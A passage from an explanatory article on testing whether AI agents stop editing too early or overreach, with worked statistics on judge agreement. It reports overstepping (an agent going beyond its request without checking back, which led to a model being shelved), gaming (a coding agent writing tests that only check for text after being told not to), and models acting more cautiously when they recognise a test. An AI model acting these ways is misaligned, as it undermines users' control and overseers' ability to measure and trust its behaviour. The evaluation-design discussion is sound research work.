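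The model's developer can use the two error columns to decide what to correct. This model does too little somewhat more often than it does too much, so training it to make even smaller edits would be a mistake.

An agent can stop too early or do too much in either setting. It might stop when the page still takes 7.8 seconds in the first, or add the 600-line rewrite in the second, so the test should record both shortfall and overshoot in every case, along with their size. A page that takes 2.4 seconds when the display allows 1.5 has failed, but it is far more useful than one that takes 7.8. To measure overshoot, the tester can remove parts of the patch and time the page again, as described earlier.

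The model should see each of the two cases in a fresh session, or it could work out the answer by comparing them. The clues should also vary, because if a wall display always meant a large change, a model could learn that rule and pass without considering time limits. Some settings should leave the standard unclear, so that the right response is to ask, or to do Step A and offer Step B. EDIT-Bench dropped problems that were too ambiguous, but a test of stopping can use them if it gives credit for asking a good question.

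### Who decides what was right

Timing the page shows whether it meets a limit of 1.5 seconds, but many cases depend on people's judgment, and people disagree. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the human patches that their own projects had previously accepted. The disagreement was mostly over finishing touches, since they rated the average human patch as 90% of the way to being acceptable.

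This kind of disagreement limits how well any model can score. If judges accepted a sound edit 68% of the time, a perfect model would pass 68 of 100 cases. If the test grouped cases into pairs and required the model to pass both, it would pass about 46 of 100 pairs (0.68 × 0.68), assuming the judges' decisions on the two cases are independent.

Raw agreement can also make judges look more reliable than they are. Two people checked 50 of the runs in OverEager-Gen, and they agreed on 44 of them, or 88%. One called 30% of the runs overeager and the other 38%, so they would have agreed on about 55% by chance (0.30 × 0.38 + 0.70 × 0.62). A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

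kappa = (0.88 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.73

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, so 0.73 is fairly good. But both people saw the program's verdict before giving their own, which may have brought their answers closer together. The program flagged 25 runs, while the two people flagged 15 and 19, so it was stricter than either.

Judges could agree on much of where an assistant should stop editing a memo by sorting possible edits into required, forbidden and optional ones. In the colleague's paragraph about the scanners, correcting "untill" is required, so an assistant that leaves it alone has done too little. Changing "maybe" to "must" is forbidden, so an assistant that makes that change has done too much. Cutting "At this point in time" is optional and shouldn't affect the assistant's score.

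Language models are cheaper judges, but their verdicts need checking, as the test of how agents react to questions showed. Models can also write poor tests. Chi and colleagues first had a coding agent write the tests for EDIT-Bench, but it often wrote tests that only checked for particular text in the code, even after they had told it not to. A model that tends to add safeguards might also approve of them in another model's work.

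Models may be more useful for finding faults in a test. OpenAI says newer models can examine prompts, tests and patches in much greater depth than before. For example, a model could point out an incorrect sum, and a person could confirm the mistake.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary work. Suppose it recognises 40% of the cases and overshoots in 5% of those, but overshoots in 20% of the rest. The measured rate is then 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20%, or 14%, while the rate for users who never look like testers is 20%. A test can also overstate the rate, because a model that expects hidden tests might add checks for every unusual input when it wouldn't do so for a colleague.

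Testers can build cases from real, cluttered projects, since a folder with five files and one obvious trap looks artificial. OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its own use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Those flags cover more than overreach, and they are little help in detecting work that stopped too early, because real tasks seldom come with a known standard to judge them against.

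A good result for one model also may not hold for its successor. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back.

Testers can check whether recognizing a test changes the model's behavior by comparing runs in which its reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. In the example above, if the reasoning always mentioned a suspected test, they would find overshoot rates of 5% in the first group and 20% in the second. If it sometimes didn't, some of the cautious runs would end up in the second group, and the measured gap would be smaller than the real one.
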